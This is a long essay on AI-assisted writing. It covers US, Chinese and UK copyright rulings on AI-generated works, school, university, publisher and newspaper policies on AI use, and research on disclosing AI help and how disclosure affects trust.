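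The Office also points out that the same prompt can produce many different outputs. I find this less convincing, because some image generators let users fix the random starting point and get nearly the same picture every time, which gives them no more control over how the picture looks. The Office seems to recognise the problem, because it also says that the issue is control, not predictability.

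The comparison with dice fits early image generators better than it fits a conversation about a draft. If a writer tells a chatbot to delete the second sentence and change "condemn" to "question" in the third, she has made two specific choices about the wording. The Office accepts that tools for changing selected parts of an image can give users control over individual elements, and would decide case by case whether the result is original enough. A similar approach to text would credit her for the choices she dictated, though two small edits would hardly make her the author of the whole draft.

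The U.S. Copyright Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology generally available in January 2025. It could reach a different conclusion if users gained so much control over the expression that the system's contribution became rote or mechanical.

Better models do not necessarily give users more control over the expression. A model that can write a fine essay from a one-line prompt makes more of the expressive choices itself. The Copyright Office adds that users may lose control as systems get better at rewriting their prompts automatically. For prose, requiring the prompt to control the expression is almost self-defeating, because a prompt that settled the wording of every sentence would already be the essay.

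### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Two US lawsuits over pictures have tested these principles. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image generated by his AI system, the Creativity Machine. The law firm Sterne Kessler's article *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain* says he described the image as "Created autonomously by machine". He listed the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner.

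The Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023. In 2025 the appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed, mainly because many provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow or children can exercise some rights after the author dies.

On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals court's ruling that a machine cannot be the author therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it. The ruling doesn't settle how much a writer has to do herself, because Thaler had said that he played no part in generating the picture.

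### Allen v. Perlmutter

In 2022 Jason Allen won an art prize at a state fair with *Theatre D'Opera Spatial*, which he had made with Midjourney. He says he put a great deal of work into it, entering prompts at least 624 times and getting four images to choose from each time. He picked one, asked for variations on it and chose again. He then corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software. His copyright application named him as the only author and did not mention AI, but the prize had been in the news, and the Copyright Office asked him how he had made the picture.

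The Office refused because Allen would not disclaim the image that Midjourney had generated, not because he had used AI. Its examiner accepted that he had "added new creative authorship" with his edits and offered to consider registering those if he disclaimed the generated image in a brief statement. Allen wanted the copyright in the whole picture, so he declined and sued. The Office says it has granted thousands of registrations for works created using AI, so its offer to Allen was not unusual.

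Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. The Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer could be an author, but it relied on what he did before taking the picture, including posing his subject, choosing the costume and arranging the light. Allen also argues that artists can adopt lucky accidents as their own. He cites a 1951 case in which the judges suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could claim copyright in the result. The U.S. Copyright Office answers that the slip would still be the engraver's own work, and that Midjourney produced nearly everything in the image Allen accepted.

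The Office has the stronger argument, at least for the version of Midjourney Allen used. It found no sign in the record that his first 623 prompts affected how the system handled the 624th. Allen also weakened his case by refusing to reveal his prompts, which he said would be like explaining a magic trick. Without them, nobody can check how closely the output matched his instructions.

In January 2026 the Office asked the federal court in Colorado to uphold its refusal. *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Law360's page tracking the case, still listed no ruling in June 2026. A decision may not settle much for writers. The judge has to decide whether the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful, based on the record the Office had. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only order it to reconsider his application. The Office also told the court that the case does not concern newer models, which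 let users edit an image step by step in plain English.

### China and the United Kingdom

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled the other way on similar facts. In *Li v. Liu*, a copyright infringement case, Li had made an image with Stable Diffusion, another AI image generator. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the Beijing court, like the American courts, required a human author. But it found that Li met this requirement by choosing more than 150 prompts and then making adjustments, because the image reflected his "intellectual achievements" and personal expression.

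Allen describes much the same method, so the disagreement is about how to classify this kind of work. The Beijing court saw Li's choices as part of the expression, while the US Copyright Office would treat them as instructions and ideas. The Beijing ruling does not bind other Chinese courts. Japan's official 2024 guidelines fall between the two positions. They treat both the amount of instruction and the number of attempts as relevant, whereas the US Copyright Office regards the number of attempts as only a measure of effort.

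The United Kingdom has had a rule since 1988 for computer-generated works that have no human author. The rule treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and protects the work for 50 years after it is made. Thaler's picture, which was denied copyright in the US because no human had made it, seems to fit this rule.

The rule is less clear about chatbots, because the person who types a request has arranged for an essay to exist, but so, in a sense, has the company that built the model. In 2022 the UK's Intellectual Property Office noted that no court had applied the rule to AI. It left the rule in place because it could not tell whether abolishing it would encourage or discourage innovation. The government opened another consultation in December 2024, and the rule was still law in January 2025, when the U.S. Copyright Office described it.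 Under such a rule, a student might be the legal author of an essay she had only requested, but her examiner could still fail her for submitting it.

### Three drafts under the US test

The student's corrected paragraph about free buses is the easiest case. The software only fixed her spelling and grammar, so everything creative in the paragraph is hers. She wouldn't need to mention the grammar check if she registered the essay, because the Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material only if the work contains more than a trivial amount of it.

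Suppose instead that she starts from the chatbot's paragraph about fairer, greener towns. She keeps the first sentence, replaces the second with a description of her crowded bus, and rewrites the third as her own verdict. She owns the copyright in the two sentences she wrote, but anyone may copy the first. If she had only corrected the chatbot's punctuation, she would have no copyright in the paragraph.

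In practice, a person often changes some of the words in a sentence and leaves the rest, so her share is harder to separate than Kashtanova's share of a picture. An edit history would help her prove what she changed. With a book, she might also own the copyright in the selection and arrangement of the material, which would give her some protection against anyone who reproduced the whole book, even if many of its sentences were free to copy.

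If Professor Jones accepts the chatbot's paragraph as it stands, she has no copyright in it, though she may have some in her prompt if it is unusually creative. Reading the paragraph carefully, agreeing with it and promising to take responsibility for it would make no difference. She may well qualify as an author under the medical journals' criteria, but she could own the copyright in very few of her paper's sentences, mainly those that kept the wording of her notes. Other people could reprint the rest without her permission, so a publisher has a commercial reason to ask how she wrote the paper.

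## Why do schools, journals and publishers draw the line in different places?

Institutions disagree about AI help largely because they want different things from a text. A publisher may ask a professor how she wrote her paper because it wants to own the text, while her university may ask a student the same question to find out what he can do.

Suppose four people each write a rough draft about the town's free buses and have a chatbot rewrite it. The first is our student, and her teacher loses the evidence of how she writes and perhaps of how she argues. The second is a researcher reporting how many drivers switched to the bus. Her readers want the finding, so they lose little if the chatbot keeps her figures and qualifications, but she still has to decide for herself what the figures show. The third is a columnist, whose readers want one person's view in that person's voice, and the rewrite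 may remove both. The fourth manages the bus depot and is telling drivers about a new timetable, and nobody cares who chose the words as long as the memo is accurate and clear.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, notes in *AI Best Practices for Authors* that many people now use AI to draft emails, slideshows and recommendations. Most emails and slideshows resemble the depot manager's memo. Recommendations differ because an employer wants the referee's own judgement of the candidate, and praise that a chatbot added to fill the page could mislead the employer.

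Many texts also serve two purposes. A research paper reports a finding, but hiring committees also use it to judge the researcher. This may explain why, in a survey by a committee at MIT, most respondents accepted AI help with spelling, grammar and code in research, but most rejected it for drafting paragraphs from an outline or notes. If a paper only had to report a finding, having AI draft it from the researcher's own notes would be fairly harmless. Some respondents may also have felt that researchers work out what their results mean by writing them up. Most also rejected AI for peer review, which is easier to explain because an editor chooses a reviewer for that person's judgement. Only 12% of the people the committee approached replied, so the survey is weak evidence about MIT as a whole.

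### The AI Assessment Scale

Drawing the line is hardest for schools, because an essay written at home no longer shows much about the student who hands it in. According to surveys cited in *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (2026), 94% of UK undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work in 2026, up from 88% the year before. The MIT committee reported in August 2026 that AI can credibly answer "almost any written assignment" in the institute's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs and programming tasks.

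Few universities have responded with a general ban. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) examined 55 policy documents, mostly from universities but some from publishers and other bodies. Only four prohibited AI by default, while 24 permitted it within limits and 14 left the decision to staff. Nearly half the documents were British and some institutions supplied several, so these figures don't show how common each policy is.

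The best-known way to set limits is the AI Assessment Scale, which teachers use to tell students how much AI a task allows. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) reports that it exists in over thirty languages. The current version is the second, which Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024), in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, explain with an example for each level. The middle columns below follow the chart for students, *The AI Assessment Scale* (Perkins, Furze and colleagues, 2024):

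| Level | Name | What the student may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | use no AI at any point | a handwritten, supervised exercise on sentence structure and rhetoric |
| 2 | AI Planning | use AI for planning, ideas and research, then develop the results | a storyboard for a documentary |
| 3 | AI Collaboration | have AI draft and refine text, then evaluate and change what it produces | the write-up of an experiment the student has already done |
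| 4 | Full AI | use AI throughout, while directing it and thinking critically | a software project with any AI coding tool |
| 5 | AI Exploration | devise new uses of AI, perhaps together with the teacher | a system that gives dancers live feedback on their movements |

At Level 2, the student could take her central idea about the cost of buses from a chatbot if she developed it herself. At Level 3, she could also have it paraphrase her draft if she then checked the paraphrase and put back the words "mostly" and "some".

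In the first version of the scale, Level 3 allowed students to use AI to improve the clarity of their own writing but not to create new content, and they had to attach their original text as an appendix. Perkins and colleagues dropped the appendix and expanded the level to include drafting because teachers had no reliable way to verify the original text or enforce the limit. A grammar check and a chatbot's first draft now fall under the same level. This may not matter much for a report on an experiment, but in an English course it removes the distinction a teacher is most likely to need.

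Perkins and colleagues say that no level is better than another. They replaced the original traffic-light colours, which had made Level 1 look bad and Level 5 good, and added a circular version of the chart. They have not issued a third version, but Furze (2026), in *Beyond Scales*, thinks one already exists in schools' adaptations. Saskatoon Public Schools in Canada presents the categories as unnumbered alternatives. At Berkeley College in the United States, Jason Gulya has students rate each step of their writing process on the scale and defend the rating, for example by explaining what they would have lost by moving from Level 3 to Level 4. Students then use the scale to practise judgement, and it depends less on their obeying a limit.

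### Sydney's secure and open assessments

The University of Sydney no longer limits AI use in unsupervised work. *The Sydney Assessment Framework* divides all assessments into two types. *Secure* assessments take place in person under supervision, and include exams, tests, oral examinations and observed work on placements. The examiner decides whether students may use AI in them. *Open* assessments cover everything else, including essays and dissertations, and teachers cannot ban or restrict AI in them.

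Open assessments are mainly for learning, and secure ones test whether students have learned. The university spreads secure assessments across a whole degree and doesn't require one in every course. It expects a student who lets a chatbot write every essay to fail when she has to show the same knowledge under supervision. Curtin University, also in Australia, adopted a similar rule in January 2026 and switched off its AI detector.

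Sydney rejects scales and traffic lights for open work. In *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, it argues that any restriction staff can't enforce "damages assessment validity", meaning that the mark no longer measures what it is meant to measure. If a teacher sets an essay at Level 2, a high mark should mean that the student can turn a plan into good prose, but it may only mean that she ignored the limit. Her honest classmates are then worse off than if the teacher had set no limit, because they write their own prose while she can use AI for hers.

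Perkins and colleagues accept that teachers can't control AI in unsupervised work, but reply that the scale is meant to help teachers redesign tasks and talk to students about what is appropriate. Furze (2025), in *How (not) to use the AIAS*, names using the scale for security as the first major mistake schools make with it, and says this leaves them with only "a colourful piece of paper and a hopeful expectation".

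Both sides agree about what teachers can control but disagree about whether to set a limit anyway. Sydney has the better argument when the work counts towards a grade, because a limit then penalises honest students. When the work is only for practice, a limit can be useful even if nobody enforces it, just as a training plan can help a runner who is free to skip it. Sydney comes close to accepting this when it tells teachers to treat AI as a menu and advise students which choices are better for learning.

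Sydney wants to give marks for open assessments because marks make students work, and it suggests that these assessments should probably carry more weight than the secure ones. A weakness of this model is that a final grade would mix what students can do alone with what they can do using software. To avoid this, some disciplines were considering grading only the secure assessments and marking the rest pass or fail.

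### MIT's menu and the teachers' own use of AI

The MIT committee was more inclined to keep an option between unrestricted use and a ban. It proposed that every course choose and explain one of four policies: unrestricted AI use, AI as a support tool only, required use, or a complete ban. It expected the support-only policy to suit many courses. Under this policy, students may use AI to brainstorm, edit or debug, as they might ask a classmate or teaching assistant for help, but not to produce a substantial part of the solution.

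The committee admitted that people disagree about what "support" means, and that some think an outline from a chatbot already goes too far. It also warned that a complete ban is hard to enforce and could lead to undetected cheating and false accusations. The support-only policy has the same problem, because a teacher can't see whether a student using AI at home stopped at brainstorming.

The committee thought AI detectors were unlikely to notice if a student had AI write her outline or edit a section, which are the cases a support-only policy has to separate. It expected that as detectors improved, students would turn to better "humanizers", programs that disguise AI text. MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's result as sufficient evidence by itself.

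The committee preferred that instructors use more oral exams, portfolios and class discussions of work done at home, rather than simply put more weight on timed exams. A two-hour exam leaves little time for thought, and students have less reason to struggle with a long problem set if it hardly affects their grade.

Students at MIT also complained of a double standard when instructors used AI for slides, feedback or grading but restricted it for everyone else. Some asked "Why should I bother coming to class" if the lecture is AI-generated. The committee strongly recommended that instructors explain how and why they use AI to grade or to generate substantial teaching material.

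Different rules for teachers and students are not necessarily hypocritical. A lecturer's slides don't test whether she can make slides, so she can reasonably have AI draw an animation that she would forbid a design student to generate. Feedback is a harder case, because a student who has spent a week on an essay usually wants her teacher's judgement of it. The committee suggested letting students use an AI grader themselves to get comments before the teacher marked their work. The committee used no AI-generated text in its own report, but it had ChatGPT look for redundant sections in early drafts, which would count as support under its menu.

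### One sentence at a time

Universities can apply different rules to AI use in theses. The MIT committee wanted every thesis to include a statement about how its author used AI. At Sydney a dissertation is an open assessment, so supervisors can't ban AI from it. The philosopher P.D. Magnus drafted a much stricter policy for his department in the summer of 2026 and published it that November in *Our AI policy* (News For Wombats, 2026).

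Magnus's department forbids students to have AI write any part of a thesis. They may use a tool such as Grammarly or Microsoft Word's grammar checker if it suggests specific changes to a sentence or less and lets them accept or reject each one. They must declare this help. But they may not have a chatbot correct the grammar of a whole section and return an edited version.

Suppose the student's paragraph about free buses came from such a thesis. She would follow the rule if she accepted nine small corrections from Word one by one, but break it if a chatbot returned the paragraph with the same nine changes, even though the two versions would be identical.

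The best defence of the rule is that it makes her look at each change. When a chatbot returns a whole section, she has to find the changes herself, and some of them may alter her argument. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, a grammar edit reversed a student's claim about self-driving cars. In philosophy, even deleting the word "mostly" can make a defensible claim false.

However, the rule doesn't guarantee this attention, because she can click "accept" nine times without reading anything. She could also have a word processor compare the chatbot's version with hers and approve or reject each difference. This would give her as much control as Grammarly does, but the policy would still forbid it.

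Small changes can also add up. If a tool offers a smoother version of each of the four sentences in her paragraph and she accepts them all, she has a paraphrase. The department tries to prevent this by banning the "fully generative" options in such tools. But she could still end up far from her own wording by approving a program's replacement of one clause in each sentence.

The distinction makes sense as a working habit but not as a boundary between assistance and substitution. Requiring students to examine every change, whatever software suggests it, would fit the rule's purpose better. The existing rule is more practical in one respect, because students can easily tell whether they are following it.

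The department is more lenient about ideas. It doesn't explicitly forbid students to brainstorm with a chatbot, though it warns that models can reproduce other people's ideas without citing them, and encourages students to talk to humans instead. Magnus says that his colleagues disagreed about this part. A student may comply with the policy if she takes her central argument from a chatbot's question and declares it, but she violates the policy if she has AI correct the commas in a section. If a philosophy thesis mainly tests whether someone can construct an argument, the policy should protect the reasoning more than the wording, but it does the opposite. The department may have had good reasons to be lenient about ideas, since philosophers have always taken ideas from conversation and nobody can monitor a student's chats.

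The school's ban on using AI to format a bibliography has little to do with authorship. The school allows reference managers such as Zotero, which apply fixed rules to data the student enters, but a chatbot might change a reference or invent one.

### Books and newspapers

A scholarly publisher can be more relaxed about grammar correction than a university because it isn't assessing its authors for a degree. Penn State University Press's *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* doesn't require authors to disclose grammar correction or light copyediting done by AI. A philosopher could therefore use AI to correct the grammar in a whole chapter of her book without telling the press, although she might have been forbidden to do the same with her thesis.

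The press requires authors to disclose a "substantive AI contribution", which includes generating text, drafting much of it or reorganising its structure. The reordered version of the bus paragraph would count. The paraphrase is harder to classify, because the policy has no clear limit for light copyediting. The same definition covers the press's scholarly books and its fiction. That seems too uniform, since exact wording usually matters much less in a history book than in a novel.

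The Authors Guild offers a "Human Authored" certification mark for readers who care where the words came from. At its launch in January 2025, the mark covered books whose text a human had written, with an allowance for minor AI uses such as spelling and grammar checks. Readers may not realize that it shows only that some person wrote the book, not necessarily the named author. By that standard alone, Andre Agassi's memoir would qualify, although J.R. Moehringer wrote it.

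Newspapers draw the line in different places even for the same kind of article. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* added a note to a column in which the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann criticised President Trump's tariffs. According to the note, quoted in Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor's Anti-Trump Article*, Hausmann had used AI to condense a longer draft before submitting it. The newspaper's code forbids AI "in the writing process".

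Hausmann's case is much milder than publishing an essay that AI wrote from a bare prompt. He had written a longer text, and the AI shortened it, as newspaper editors do with articles every day. But it may also have dropped some of his qualifications or rewritten his sentences. Readers who came for an economist's analysis lost little, provided he checked the result, though those who also wanted his prose lost more. Mediaite found the column hard to follow and oddly phrased.

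Less than two weeks later, according to Press Gazette, the *Wall Street Journal* defended Stanley Druckenmiller's AI-written column as his "genuine opinion". Both articles gave an outside expert's view of public affairs, so their purpose doesn't explain why only one broke its newspaper's rules. The *Journal* seems to think that readers want to know what a famous investor believes, whoever phrases it. The *Financial Times* may think its readers are paying for the writing too, or it may just want a rule that spares its editors from arguing about how much AI use is too much. A total ban does that well, but it treats Hausmann's cuts the same way as a column that a chatbot invented.

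*AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that the *Washington Post* goes further, requiring guest writers to confirm that their work was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". Pangram flagged 17 of the newspaper's guest articles as partly or wholly AI-written. Read literally, though, the rule also forbids using a spell-checker. If nearly every writer breaks it, editors need another standard to decide which breaches matter.

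A writer can also satisfy one institution while breaking another's rules. Ellis, an academic, published an AI-written opinion piece in the *Sydney Morning Herald* without declaring that she had used AI. Her university called it appropriate, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). The newspaper's owner, Nine, allows AI for research and ideas but not for writing stories. The university may have cared mainly whether the argument was hers, but it could not waive Nine's rule.

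News reporting has stricter requirements for wording. Press Gazette reports that the *New York Times* attributed a quotation to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was an AI-generated summary of his views. An accurate summary would have been enough in a business memo, but news readers take quotation marks to mean that the person said those words.

### Who loses under strict rules?

One objection to banning AI editing is that a ban favors people who can get human editing. The sentence the *Financial Times* cited from its code forbids only AI, so it would have allowed Hausmann to ask a research assistant to shorten his column. A student whose mother is an editor has a similar advantage over one whose parents don't speak English.

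The fairest reply is to apply the same limit to help from people and help from AI. A course that doesn't let a friend rewrite a student's essay need not let a chatbot do it. The MIT committee follows this principle when it compares AI with a classmate or teaching assistant. But a teacher can't see what a chatbot or a student's mother contributes, so applying the same limit won't always produce equal results.

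Another reply is that access to AI is unequal too. The MIT committee worried about students who pay $200 or more a month for systems that can complete a large project overnight, while their classmates use weaker ones. MIT gives everyone up to $30 of AI credit a month, which some users consider too little. Unequal access is a serious problem for software projects, but it is a weaker reason to ban AI editing, because a student doesn't need the most expensive model to correct her grammar.

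Strict rules about wording are also harder on second-language writers, even apart from the risk that a detector will flag their work. Under the philosophy department's rule, a fluent writer might consider three suggestions on a page, while a second-language writer might consider thirty. The second-language writer has more to gain from seeing each change if she is less likely to notice when a chatbot's smoother sentence means something else, but a marked-up copy of a whole section would protect her just as well.

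Moving assessment into supervised rooms can be worse for disabled students than restricting AI at home. The Mind File's *The off-ramp* argues that Sydney's model "will roll back inclusive education practice", because only the secure assessments will count as proof that a student has earned a degree. Sydney requires supervisors to be able to restrict devices such as smart glasses and earpieces. It also notes that manufacturers are adding AI to hearing aids, so a student may need a device that a supervisor has to exclude.

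Perkins and colleagues say that even a Level 1 assessment must accommodate assistive technology. In their example, students who can't write by hand get a scribe or a simple tablet with a keyboard. This works because the exercise tests sentence structure, not handwriting. Dictation software could replace the scribe, but a program that also tidied the student's sentences would do part of the exercise for her.

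Sydney can reply that it wants relatively few secure assessments, that these need not all be written exams, and that students would get proper preparation, adjustments and sometimes several attempts. This would help many students, but a student who works slowly and finds it hard to speak may do badly in every live format. Returning to essays written at home would not solve her problem, because employers would have little reason to trust the mark. Some instructors at MIT asked for rooms with no computers, or with computers that limit AI, where students could complete extended assignments. If her university could afford to staff such rooms for long enough, she could spend several days on an essay and still show that it was her own work.

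## When should AI help be disclosed, and what does disclosure cost?

A university that can't afford to supervise students while they write long essays could ask them to state how they used AI. A note at the end of an essay costs far less than staffing a room, and most journals already rely on such notes. But a note only helps if the reader can still use the work after learning how AI was used in it.

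### What disclosure can put right

Suppose a student sits an exam that tests unaided writing and adds a note that ChatGPT wrote her answer. She hasn't deceived anyone, but the examiner can't give her a mark, because the answer isn't evidence of how she writes.

A research paper is often different. The researcher who studied how many drivers switched to the free buses could have a model draft the paper from her results, then check the draft herself and tell readers that a model wrote it. Readers would still get the finding they wanted. Her name on the paper would mean that she vouches for the data and has checked the draft, but not that she wrote the prose.

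A researcher who discloses that a model helped with drafting changes what people consider her the author of, so the model's drafting no longer counts as substitution. A student taking an exam can't change this through disclosure, because the examiner decides what the exam tests.

Disclosure has limits in research too. Pennock, with David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, discusses papers for which an AI agent did nearly all the work and nobody qualifies as an author. They recommend that people contribute more from the start. Disclosing the agent's role would be honest, but it would not give the paper an author. A peer reviewer who admits that a chatbot wrote her report has a similar problem, because she still hasn't given the editor her own judgement.

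### Intentional and substantial use

Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, distinguish between mandatory, optional and unnecessary disclosure. They would make it mandatory only when the use of AI is both intentional and substantial. Use is *intentional* if the researcher employs AI directly, with a specific goal in mind. It is *substantial* if it produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports the study's conclusions, or if it directly affects the content. In practice, this means using AI to do at least one of these things:

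- make decisions that directly affect the results
- generate content, data or images
- analyse content, data or images

Grammar correction usually doesn't meet this threshold. A researcher whose word processor underlines a typo hasn't used AI intentionally. If she asks a chatbot to correct her grammar, the use is intentional, but Resnik and Hosseini don't count editing for grammar, spelling or organisation as substantial, so disclosure is optional. Exempting organisation seems too lenient, since reordering the student's paragraph about free buses changed her argument.

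Translation is harder to classify because the system produces all the wording for claims that are entirely the researcher's. If "content" includes wording, the system has generated content and she must disclose that. This is the safer reading, since a reader who finds an odd claim in the paper needs to know that it may be a mistranslation.

A hypothesis that a model suggested clearly affects the content of a study. But the test of intention may leave a loophole, because a researcher who asks only for help with her grammar might get a hypothesis as well, just as our student got her idea about cost from a question she hadn't asked for. It makes sense to judge the researcher's intention when she chooses to pursue the hypothesis.

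Other researchers rank these three cases in the same order. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) had 109 computer scientists rate the need to disclose AI help with 21 tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). Proposing new hypotheses averaged 3.54, translating a paper 3.31, and editing for readability below 2.5. Ratings rose by about half a point if the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much if the author led and checked the AI's work closely. Respondents disagreed widely, so an average near the middle of the scale doesn't mean that most thought disclosure moderately necessary.

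Hosseini once wanted researchers to disclose all AI help with writing, but he has changed his mind. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues argue that AI is becoming part of the word processor, like the thesaurus, which nobody acknowledges using. They add that writers can't keep track of which sentences AI affected, that journals can't enforce a disclosure rule, and that disclosure may reveal to reviewers that English is the author's second language.

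The last argument is the strongest, because reviewers may be biased against such authors. The argument from enforcement would apply equally to hypotheses, since a journal can't check where those came from either. Hosseini himself rejects a similar argument in his paper with Pennock, on the grounds that journals didn't accept ghostwriting even though they could never reliably detect human ghostwriters.

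Abdulhai and colleagues found that grammar edits can change a writer's claims, whereas Hosseini and colleagues assume that a model asked to improve grammar and style will do only that. A writer who has compared the edited text with her draft can reasonably treat the help as minor. Without that comparison, she may not know what she is failing to disclose.

### What publishers now ask for

Oxford University Press updated its guidelines on 10 September 2026. It now expects book and journal authors to disclose any significant use of AI, and to review and verify whatever the AI generated. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports the survey behind the change, which covered more than 2,600 researchers. Support for disclosure was strong, but 74% were unclear about what to disclose. Only 36% kept records of their AI use, and 44% worried that disclosing it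 would harm how others saw their work. One respondent was so unsure of the rules that they tried to make their AI use "undetectable".

Springer Nature published its own framework the same day, according to Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026). *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts AI use by risk:

| Level | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
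| Green | polishing language, suggesting a structure | permitted; disclosure "enhances trust" |
| Amber | extensive copy-editing, suggesting methods, comparing results with earlier work | permitted with human oversight, checking and disclosure |
| Red | presenting an AI-generated hypothesis as human, inventing data, delegating peer review | not permitted |

Disclosure would remove the objection to the hypothesis in the bottom row, but not to the invented data or the delegated review.

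The publisher's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says that authors should declare AI copy-editing, even if it is light, though this table alone might suggest otherwise. This reverses the 2023 policy of the publisher's flagship journal, *Nature*, which exempted copy-editing. Such a change by a large publisher, on the most common question, helps explain Oxford's 74%.

Sage, another academic publisher, requires disclosure of generative tools such as ChatGPT but not assistive ones such as Grammarly, according to *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*. Like the philosophy department's rule for theses, this policy can treat identical corrections differently depending on which tool made them. Springer Nature's approach avoids this problem.

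### A vague statement and an informative one

Suppose the researcher studying free buses had Claude rewrite two parts of her paper and took one of her hypotheses from ChatGPT. She could write this:

> The author used AI tools to improve the readability of this article.

The statement is true, but it would lead most readers to think that she had no other help. Here is a more informative one about the same work:

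> I wrote a full draft, and Claude rewrote the introduction and discussion for clarity. I compared the rewritten sections with my draft and restored three qualifications it had removed. ChatGPT suggested that drivers living near frequent routes would be more likely to switch, which became my second hypothesis. I searched for earlier studies of this and cite the two I found. I take responsibility for the whole article.

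Readers can now give her credit for the first hypothesis but not the second, and they know which passages to check for changes in meaning. A code from Xexéo's faceted model would be shorter, but it wouldn't identify the hypothesis.

She probably doesn't need to publish her prompts as well. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* recommends including them mainly when other researchers need them to judge whether a study's methods and findings are sound. That would apply if a model had sorted her interviews into categories, for example, but not if it had tidied her introduction.

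In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) tested whether a form can help authors write better disclosure statements. Authors use DAISY to report how much AI contributed to six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading, and the form turns their answers into a statement they can edit. Thirty-one researchers each wrote a disclosure for a paper they had helped to write, first without help and then with the form.

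Ahmetoglu and colleagues checked each statement for six details: the tool, its version, where in the paper the authors used it, for what purpose, how much, and who takes responsibility. Statements written without the DAISY form contained 1.90 of these details on average, compared with 4.42 for those written with it. The average length rose from 260 to 388 characters. Most people stated the purpose even without the form, but only 16% said where in the paper they had used AI, compared with 81% when they used the form.

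One participant first wrote that ChatGPT had helped with "grammar edits" and that "All content was written and reviewed by the authors." After using the form, the participant gave a different version number and reported that ChatGPT had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. The first statement was wrong as well as vague, perhaps because the participant had forgotten the other uses until filling in the form.

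Participants always used DAISY second, so some of the improvement may come from having another try. The form also supplies some of the details it scored well on, such as the sentence about responsibility. The example is therefore better evidence for DAISY than the average score, because a template could not have supplied the figures and tables.

A complete statement can still be uninformative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure, word for word, in 95 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The disclosure describes what the language model did, denies that the model had any part in the ideas or methods, and accepts full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi ruled out shared authors as the explanation, and the detector Pangram flagged the disclosure itself as AI-generated.

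### Readers want to know more than writers want to tell

In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave each of 727 Americans a short description of someone writing with AI. Participants imagined being either the reader or the writer, and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. The descriptions varied in whether the writer could have produced a similar text without AI, how much effort they made, whether they steered the AI towards a clear goal, and whether they used its output almost unchanged.

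When all four factors were low, so that the AI took the lead, writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of thinking disclosure necessary. If 80% of readers thought it necessary in such a case, only about 45% of writers would agree. If the writer steered the AI and the other factors stayed low, readers and writers would be almost equally likely to think disclosure necessary, based on the coefficients that Fang and colleagues report. The disagreement is therefore widest when the writer contributed least to the direction of the text, which is also when readers have the most reason to want disclosure.

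Readers were also more likely to want disclosure if the writer couldn't have managed without AI or had used its output directly. The writer's effort made no detectable difference.

More surprisingly, the text's purpose (to teach, to entertain or to let readers evaluate the writer) made no detectable difference to whether participants thought the writer should disclose using AI. This doesn't show that disclosure works as well in an exam as in a blog post, because participants weren't asked whether disclosure would be enough, and every description stated that nobody had explicitly forbidden AI.

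### The loss of trust

Writers have some reason not to disclose AI use, because disclosure can reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments on how people react when someone discloses using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants and that trust fell in every one. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

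Trust still fell when the person said that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. They attribute the loss of trust to people seeing work done with AI as less legitimate.

Trust fell further if someone else exposed the AI use. A writer who expects to be found out should therefore disclose it herself.

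Disclosure may do less harm in research. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, who showed people research abstracts with different statements about how much a language model had contributed. Abstracts that a person had written and a model had edited got the highest ratings for clarity. Those that a model had written entirely got the lowest ratings for quality and trust. Without a statement, participants speculated about where the text came from, and they trusted it more when there was a disclosure.

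The two sets of results may both be right. Disclosure is unwelcome news to a client who assumes that a designer works by hand, but a scientist who already suspects AI use in every abstract may be relieved to learn that a model only edited this one. If these expectations explain the difference, the penalty should shrink as people come to expect AI use, at least for light help. But the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, in which Schilke and Reimann explain their findings, leaves open whether the penalty will fade.

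### How much AI use goes undisclosed

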